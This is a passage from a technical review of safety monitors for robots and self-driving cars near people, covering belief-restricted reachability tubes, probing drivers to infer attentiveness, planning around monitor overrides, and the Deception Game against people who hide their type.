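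The robot doesn't know her role or β, so it keeps a joint belief over both, allowing β to be 0.1, 1 or 20. It updates this belief from her recent driving and averages the probability of each candidate path over the six combinations of role and β. It discards every path with a probability of 0.001 or less. From the remaining paths, it takes the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate at any moment. These four limits define the actions the monitor guards against, and the computer looks up a precomputed tube for them.

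The limits make the monitor somewhat more cautious than the remaining paths require. If one remaining path involves hard braking and another involves a sharp turn, the monitor guards against a driver who does both at once, even if no remaining path combines them.

When the driver fits neither role, β = 0.1 becomes the most probable value in both. All the candidate paths then have similar probabilities and pass the threshold, so the limits widen again and the monitor returns to the full tube. The list of candidate paths has to include the harshest manoeuvres the car can perform, or the limits will never reach their full width. It also can't be too long, because with more than 1,000 equally likely paths, each would have a probability below 0.001, and the rule would discard all of them when the robot should guard against everything.

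### How often the monitor overrides the planner

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each combination of scene, driver and monitor. The modelled driver followed the leader–follower model closely, the noisy driver followed it less well, and the unmodelled driver held her controls constant, as a distracted person might.

| Scene and driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, restricted tube | Gain in the robot's reward |
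|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

It is unclear whether the override figures are counts or percentages. The paper defines them as the average number of time steps in which the monitor is active, but describes the drop from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations. If the figures are counts, the drop is 80%. If they are percentages of all time steps, it is 18.6 percentage points, close to the paper's 20%. The collision figures also suggest percentages, because the paper defines them as a number too, yet one of them is 25 and a test has only 20 encounters. Either way, with a modelled driver the monitor intervened about a fifth as often as before at the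 roundabout and about a third as often on the highway. With an unmodelled driver it intervened almost as often as before in both scenes.

No collisions occurred in any of these tests. That is encouraging but not strong evidence of safety, since even with a 14% risk of collision per encounter, 20 encounters would pass without a collision about 5% of the time.

Two further tests show why the monitor needs to estimate both hidden states, the driver's role and β. When the robot estimated only the role, it collided with the unmodelled driver in 25% of encounters (presumably five out of 20), because it kept relying on a model that didn't describe her and used a tube too small for what she did. When the robot estimated only β, using a model in which drivers ignore the robot, it had no collisions, but the override figure with a modelled driver was 24.7, slightly above the full tube's 23.3. This driver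 was making room for the robot, which counted as irrational behaviour under that model, so β fell and the monitor went back to guarding against everything.

The savings are probably optimistic, because the modelled and noisy drivers followed the same kind of model that the monitor used to interpret them. The unmodelled driver was also an easy case in one respect, because she was unresponsive from the start and the robot could notice this before it relied on the smaller tube. A driver who slows down as though to yield and then accelerates would be a harder test.

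Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded traffic encounters, treating one car in each as the robot. They compared both tubes with the smallest one their method could produce, which guards only against the range of accelerations and turning rates the other driver used over the next two seconds. The restricted tube was much closer to this minimum size, while the full tube was far larger. Recorded cars entered the restricted tube in fewer encounters than the full one.

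But real drivers still entered even the smallest tube, so it was more conservative than their driving. People regularly drive in places that are safe only if the other driver doesn't take the worst possible action. The replay shows how often a monitor would have flagged normal driving as unsafe, but not whether it would have prevented a crash, because the recorded cars couldn't react.

### Widening a learned forecast when it fails

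Many modern systems use a neural network trained on recorded traffic, which outputs a most likely action and a spread around it rather than action values that can be multiplied by β. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea of model confidence to such a network, called Trajectron++. They divide its variance by β, which ranges from 0.03 to 1. At 1 the robot uses the network's forecast unchanged, and at 0.03 the standard deviation is almost six times as large. When another driver does something to which the network assigned a low probability, β falls and the forecast widens.

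The robot then keeps a central range of accelerations and turning rates and computes everywhere the other car could go within three seconds. This is a forward calculation, like Bansal and colleagues' forecast, but its speed is new. Another neural network learns the answers in advance for a continuous range of limits, so a check takes about 4 milliseconds and the designer doesn't have to prepare a separate set for each case.

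Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two recorded scenes in which the network forecasts poorly. In the first, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With confidence scaling, the robot detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked comfortably to a halt. Without it, the robot detected the danger only 10 metres before the line. Even the hardest braking the model allows takes 22 metres at that speed, so the cars collided. In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The detection distance was 48 metres with scaling and 6 metres without it, and the robot again crashed only without scaling.

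The researchers chose both scenes as examples of rare behaviour that the network would handle poorly, and they adjusted the lowest value of β by hand until the robot was safe in those same scenes. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would prevent a crash.

Unlike Tian and colleagues' monitor, this one may not guard against every action when the robot loses confidence in the network. It keeps only the middle 7.5% of the distribution for each control, because a car that holds even a slightly unusual acceleration for three seconds can end up far from its expected position. When the robot has no confidence in the network, β is at its lowest and the range widens to cover about 41% of the actions in the network's original forecast. Braking or turning harder than that is still outside the set.

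### When someone takes an excluded action

Removing human actions from the game makes the safety guarantee conditional. If the robot is outside the restricted tube and the person takes only the remaining actions, the robot has a way to avoid her over the calculation's time horizon. If she takes any other action, the guarantee no longer holds, though the robot may still have enough room to avoid a collision.

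The chance that a person takes one of the paths discarded by Tian and colleagues' rule can be much higher than the rule's threshold. If the threshold is 0.001 and the rule discards 200 paths that each have a probability of 0.0005, there is a 10% chance that the person takes one of them. These probabilities also come from the behaviour model, which may be wrong. If the designer wants a stated miss rate, past forecast errors are a better basis for the set of movements to guard against. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses this approach in a factory robot monitor that normally guards against every movement within a speed limit for each body part. It replaces the regions reachable within those limits with regions set by conformal prediction.

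Returning to the full tube after a surprise doesn't always restore safety. Suppose the drone hovers half a metre from the walker in the corridor while she stands with her back to it, and the drone's belief rules out her stepping towards it. The monitor allows the drone to hover there because the restricted tube covers only gaps up to 0.15 metres. She then turns and walks at the drone. Even if the monitor restores the full tube at once, the drone is already deep inside it, and she can reach the drone in less than half a second. The guarantee returns only if the robot is still outside the full tube when the monitor switches back to it.

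A robot also needs time to notice that its model of a person is wrong. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) computed the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model doesn't explain a person walking in a simulated bookshop. The robot expected her to head for the door and received a new observation about every 0.45 seconds. Starting at 50% sure, it needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, depending on where she was. These times assume that she moves in the most revealing way possible.

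Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where she could walk directly away from the door. It was slowest in a cramped corner, where every move she could make was also a plausible way to start toward the door. The robot also took longer if it began with high confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore advise more caution around people in tight spaces, where the robot usually has less room to escape too.

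*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how often a simulated car fails when people act in ways it has ruled out. The car met someone crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and it ignored either possibility while it gave that possibility a probability below 20%. In 1,000 trials in which people acted only in ways the car guarded against, it never failed. When people could also act in ways that the car had given a probability as low as 5%, it failed in 3.3% of trials. With a monitor that always guarded against both possibilities, the car had no failures in either test but took about 30% longer to get through.

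*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) reports a smaller rise in a simulation where a robot arm and a person reach for objects on the same table. The collision rate rose from 1.9% with the kind of person the robot had trained on to 3.8% with one who always reached for whatever she thought the robot wanted. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to a fully cautious controller when forecasts get worse, though this can help only if the robot switches early enough.

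Even the full tube protects people only to the extent that the rest of the model is right. In Leung and colleagues' tests, the value fell below zero for a time, which their monitor should in theory have prevented. They attribute this to differences between the real car and its model. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists similar conditions for safety guarantees: an accurate model, adequate sensing, fast enough computation and enough physical ability to carry out the escape. Removing human actions adds the condition that the person will not take them, which is the hardest to test in advance because it depends on what a particular person will do next.

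## Planning that takes account of what the robot will learn

Tian and colleagues' monitor keeps updating its belief about a driver, but it computes each tube as though the robot would learn nothing more about her. The robot will have watched her longer by the time the two cars meet, and a planner that accounts for this can sometimes take a shorter route at no extra risk.

Suppose the drone can reach its goal in 10 seconds through the gap or in 20 seconds by a longer route. The walker is equally likely to be heading for the door or the window, so the forecast chance of collision in the gap is 25%. A planner that uses only its current belief takes the long route. But the drone takes 5 seconds to reach the gap, and by then it will have seen which way she turned. If she went to the door, it flies through and arrives after 10 seconds. If she went to the window, it turns back to the longer route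 and arrives after 25. The average is 17.5 seconds, and the drone never enters the gap while she might be in it. Replanning alone doesn't find this route, because the drone has already set off the long way and is no longer near the gap when it learns that the gap is clear.

To plan for what it will learn, the robot has to treat its belief about the person as part of the state. Each action then changes the positions of the robot and the person, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from what the person does. Each branch of the plan leads to both a position and a belief, so the robot can plan different moves depending on what it sees.

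The branches of a robot's plan must not split too early. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes a robot that prepares one path in case a person goes straight and another in case she turns left. The robot collided when the splitting time was guessed, because it hadn't observed enough by then, but it got past her safely when the splitting time was based on the computed learning time.

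### Nudging a driver to see how she reacts

The walker in this example shows where she is going whatever the drone does. Sometimes a robot has to act before a person reveals anything. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had a car plan actions that would show whether another driver was attentive or distracted. At each step, the car's reward is

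$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + w\,r_{\text{task}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

*H* is the entropy of the belief. It is largest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain, so the first two terms reward the car for reducing its uncertainty. The last term rewards driving well, including avoiding collisions, and *w* sets its weight.

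For example, suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive or distracted, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, an attentive driver slows down 10% of the time and a distracted one 5%, so watching her reduces the entropy by less than 0.01 bits on average. If the car nudges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 10%. Whether or not she slows down, the car ends up 90% sure of her type, and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits.

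To predict these reactions, the car assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance and chooses the best response for herself. Sadigh and colleagues learned an attentive driver's reward function from driving in a simulator, then represented a distracted driver by giving less weight to avoiding collisions. The optimisation produced three manoeuvres that nobody had programmed: nudging into the next lane, braking in front of the driver behind, and inching into a junction.

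In the user study, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. Averaged over all runs, including those in which the car only watched, the car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. For both kinds of driver, the estimates were significantly more accurate when the car probed than when it only watched. The study measured only the accuracy of the estimates, so it doesn't show that probing made the car safer or quicker.

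Probing is also most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect, because the sign that a driver is distracted is that she fails to react when a car moves towards her. The car in the study did back off from distracted drivers, by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply or reversing out of the junction. But it did so only because its reward included a collision penalty, whose weight the researchers had chosen by experiment, and the planner had no limit on the chance of a collision. Sadigh and colleagues say that safe exploration will be crucial. They did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive.

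One response is to limit the risk of each probe. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) does this by limiting how bad the worst few percent of simulated outcomes can be on average. Its car completed 96% of 500 simulated merges, compared with 82% for an earlier planner that probed without such a limit. The two planners differed in other ways too, and the simulated drivers reacted predictably to every probe. In dense, fast traffic, the car sometimes had no room for a useful probe, misjudged an aggressive driver and crashed.

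Their probes are also meant to influence the other driver. At a simulated junction, the other driver took the car's small advances as a sign that it would go first, and she gave way. But a driver who yields to a car already halfway into her path may have had little choice, so her yielding is weak evidence that she is cooperative.

### When information is worth having

An entropy bonus rewards the robot for resolving any uncertainty, even when the answer wouldn't change what it does. In the earlier example of a left turn across traffic, the robot had to wait either way, whether the oncoming driver was distracted or about to turn, so it would gain nothing by probing her to find out which.

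A planner that includes its belief in its state needs no added bonus for gathering information. If knowing the driver's type would allow a better move later, plans that reveal it already score higher. Control engineers call this dual control, because each action both moves the robot and affects what it learns. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared such a planner with one that used an information bonus in sets of 100 simulated runs. Both learned about the other driver, but the planner without the bonus consistently performed better. In one run, the planner with the bonus reduced its uncertainty early but then missed a more efficient way to overtake. Planners that ignored future learning crashed in that run, even though they kept replanning.

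Dual control takes a lot of computation, so some designers keep the bonus but gradually reduce it. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) shrink the bonus as the car's estimate of a driver's aggressiveness becomes more precise. The safety margin also shrinks, in proportion to the variance of the estimate. The car therefore probes early, while its margin is wide, and gradually turns to its task without a rule for when to stop probing.

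In 500 simulated merges, this car collided 1.2% of the time. A planner based on a later version of Sadigh and colleagues' method collided 3.0% of the time, and a dual-control planner 1.6%. The car's six crashes and the dual-control planner's eight are too close to show a difference. In a separate test, a version with a fixed margin collided least often, 0.5% of the time compared with 0.9% for the full method, but it took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6.

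Because the safety margin is tied to the variance, even a driver who behaves in a way the model can't explain may get a smaller margin. The method assumes that a driver's aggressiveness stays the same throughout the encounter, and its estimate becomes more precise with each observation, whether or not her behaviour fits the model. By contrast, when Fisac and colleagues' walker swerved around the spill, β fell and the drone gave her more room. Wang and colleagues tested only encounters between two simulated cars.

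### Planning around the monitor's overrides

A robot can also plan for what its own safety monitor will do. The monitor's override is usually a hard swerve or sudden braking, designed without regard for comfort or lost time. A planner that ignores the monitor keeps choosing efficient paths that the monitor then interrupts.

In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) built the override rule into the planner. At each point in a possible future, the planner checks whether the monitor would take over and, if so, includes the cost of the override manoeuvre. It also updates a joint belief over β and the lane the other driver wants, so that its plan accounts for what the robot will have learned by the time the monitor might take over. There are too many possible futures to consider them all, so the planner builds a tree of at most 70 points and favours branches that differ most from one another.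 Each plan took about 60 milliseconds to compute.

The researchers replayed recordings of drivers from a Waymo dataset, 50 on a highway and 50 at a junction. In one highway run, the robot car stayed behind the other car until the driver moved to the right, then overtook without triggering the monitor. On average, SHARP performed at least 16% better than a planner that avoided getting close to the other car but did not account for the monitor. The monitor still guarded against every possible human action, so this improvement did not weaken its guarantee.

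SHARP assumes that people don't react to the robot, which is true of recorded drivers. Under that assumption, the robot's actions can't change what it learns about people, so it waits for evidence instead of probing for it. SHARP also did better than the other planner in 50 runs with simulated drivers who did react. Their unexpected reactions lowered β, as people's unexpected reactions did when Bajcsy and colleagues flew drones around two people.

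### A game against someone who hides her type

In the Deception Game, Hu and colleagues change the monitor itself. As in the test described earlier, their car meets either a pedestrian or a Segway rider crossing the road, and it ignores either type while that type's probability is below 20%. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in only one direction. To guard against both, the car must allow for every speed from 2 metres per second one way to 8 the other way.

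Unlike Tian and colleagues' monitor, the Deception Game works out in advance how the belief could change. It adds the belief *b* to the value function for the game between the robot and an opponent:

$$V_{k+1}(x,b) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H \in U_H(x,b)} V_k(x',b')\Bigr\}$$

As before, ℓ measures the current distance from a collision. *U*ᴴ(*x*, *b*) contains the actions of every type whose probability is at or above the threshold, and *b′* is the robot's belief after it sees the person's action. The full version also requires the car to get past her.

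Suppose the car is 85% sure that she is riding a Segway, so it doesn't guard against her turning back. She then pauses, which might be three times as likely for a pedestrian as for a Segway rider. The probability that she is a pedestrian rises from 15% to 35%, and from the next step the car has to allow for her turning back. If the car had been 99% sure at the start, she would have had to pause for three steps to have the same effect. A monitor that holds its belief fixed treats the two cases alike, because the probability that she is a pedestrian starts below the 20% threshold in both. The Deception Game takes into account the two extra steps of warning in the second case.

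The opponent has a reason to hide her type from the car, which has a reason to make her reveal it. In one simulated run, she alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car swerved left, and she moved to intercept it in a direction that a Segway rider couldn't. This identified her as a pedestrian, too slow to cut the car off, so the car turned right and passed in front of her.

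The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the person never does anything that only a dismissed type could do. Before each of her actions, the robot must already give a probability above the threshold to at least one type that could take that action. With a threshold of zero, the assumption requires nothing more of the robot's belief, but the car must then guard against both types all the time.

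In the 1,000 simulated encounters described earlier, Hu and colleagues also tested two other planners. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Planner | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Drops unlikely types permanently | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
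| Guards against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the assumption held, the Deception Game was almost as fast as planning for the most likely type. When people violated the assumption, it lost most of its safety advantage over the planner that dropped unlikely types, with 33 failures to that planner's 37, but it was still about a third of a second faster.

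### Why a larger version loses the guarantee

These tests used a simplified car with only five numbers in the state, few enough for a computer to solve the game on a grid. A more realistic version has 18, because it adds a better model of the car and a belief over nine places the person might be going. That is too many to solve on a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to play both sides. The networks only approximate the solution, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

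The failure rate then depended heavily on whom the car met.

| Simulated person | Deception Game | Guards against everything |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to a goal with random errors | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Tries to collide, but not to mislead | 1% | 7.4% |
| Misleads the car within the assumption | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Misleads the car and breaks the assumption | 36.4% | 8.1% |

The second planner was meant to be the safe one, but its networks were approximate too. It was also so cautious that it failed or ran out of time in 55% to 85% of runs, depending on the person.

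Breaking the assumption doesn't always cause a collision. In one example, the car began 92% sure that the person would not cross the road. She moved towards the other side and later reversed abruptly, in a way the car had ruled out. The car updated its belief in time to get past her. The planner that planned only for the most likely outcome and the one that permanently dropped unlikely outcomes both hit her. The planner that guarded against every outcome stopped and ran out of time.

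The method can also work without Bayes' rule. In a junction scene from the Waymo dataset, Hu and colleagues used a neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for the other car. The simulated opponent learned to shift these predictions with small movements and then intercept the robot. A planner that only replanned with each new prediction crashed, while one trained on the Deception Game slowed down early and got through. Hu and colleagues tested only a few variations of this junction.

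### Certifying only where inference should work

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, examines how safe the 18-number version is when both the networks and the inference are imperfect. In 1,000 trials against a trained opponent, the car was safe 94.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% with a monitor that ignored the belief. These figures match the failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3% from 2023, so they probably come from the same runs and add no new evidence.

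The verification is new. Hu drew 20,000 starting states at random from those the network rated safe, simulated ten seconds from each one, and counted the unsafe runs. If *k* of *N* runs are unsafe, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result is the value of ε that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = 10^{-5}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. With 438 unsafe runs, the observed failure rate was 2.19% and ε was 2.66%, so Hu could certify the system as 97.34% safe with 99.999% confidence. The method applies a form of conformal prediction to whole runs instead of forecast errors.

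Most of the failures came from bad inference. In 475 runs, the person did something that the car had ruled out, and 338 of these runs (71%) were unsafe. When the inference held, 100 of 19,525 runs (0.5%) were unsafe. Ordinary verification can raise the certified figure by accepting only starting states that the network rates as safer, but this also excludes many states in which the inference would have worked.

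Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the inference would hold for the whole run. It rejected 4.67% of the starts in a test set. Only 107 of 20,000 new runs from accepted starts were unsafe, which raised the certified figure to 99.21%. Tightening the network's own safety rating gave 98.7%. In 101 of the 107 unsafe runs, the inference had failed in a way the classifier didn't predict.

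The 99.21% applies only to starts that pass the check. For the rest, Hu suggests handing control back to a human driver or switching to a more cautious monitor certified for that state. A delivery robot has no driver, and a cautious monitor is not necessarily safer, since the one that ignored the belief failed almost four times as often in the 1,000 trials.

The certificate also covers only one opponent, which responds in a fixed way. Hu acknowledges this but argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures, because the opponent was trained to exploit the car. This is plausible for people who fit the types on the car's list, but less convincing for people who don't, because the 2023 failure rates ranged from 0.5% to 36.4% depending on the simulated person.

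Hu also assumes that the robot's actions don't change the overall pattern of encounters. The simulations include the opponent's immediate reactions to the car, but not people who change how they respond once they know the car, as drivers did in Mun and colleagues' experiment when they learned to block a robot that always gave way. A new version of the monitor could also change the pattern of encounters. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, handles such shifts by recalibrating repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes, which improved success rates by up to 9.6% in simulations with two or three agents. Hu suggests methods like this as an extension, but the 99.21% figure was obtained without one.

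### Whether a deceptive opponent can stand in for ordinary people

A pedestrian who hesitates, looks at her phone or changes her mind can move exactly like someone hiding her intentions, though hardly anyone crosses a road to mislead a car. Either way, the car needs time to recognise her intentions, and it needs the same amount of room. Bajcsy shows that the same type of calculation can find both the most deceptive path and the one that reveals a person's goal soonest. Most people presumably walk somewhere between these extremes, so a car that can cope with the most misleading path on its list can also cope with theirs.

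Preparing for deception also restricts a robot less than preparing for every possible human action. The Deception Game car failed in only 0.5% of encounters with people who walked to a goal with random errors, and it nearly always finished in time. It used what people had already done to narrow what it expected next, so it did not have to treat them as enemies who could do anything.

The objection is that ordinary people have no reason to behave as the inference hypothesis assumes, because it places a condition on the robot's belief, which a pedestrian can't see. A deceptive opponent who obeys the hypothesis always gives some sign before she does something dangerous, but a real person who jumps back from a cyclist may give none. People may also belong to a type that isn't on the list. A runner, for example, is faster than the pedestrian and, unlike the Segway rider, can turn back.

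A car trained against deceivers may also behave strangely around other people. The game can reward it for swerving to expose an opponent's type because that opponent is never startled, but a real pedestrian might freeze or step the wrong way. The same objection applies to Sadigh and colleagues' nudges.

Assuming a deceptive opponent is easier to justify when the danger is ambiguity than when it is surprise. The 36.4% failure rate probably overstates the danger of surprise, because that opponent was looking for the worst moment to break the rule, and a startled pedestrian would find it only by chance. The size of the overstatement depends on how often real people do something the robot has ruled out. A designer could count these cases by running the robot's inference on recorded encounters, and Hu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from such data. Neither they nor Hu report a count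 for real pedestrians.
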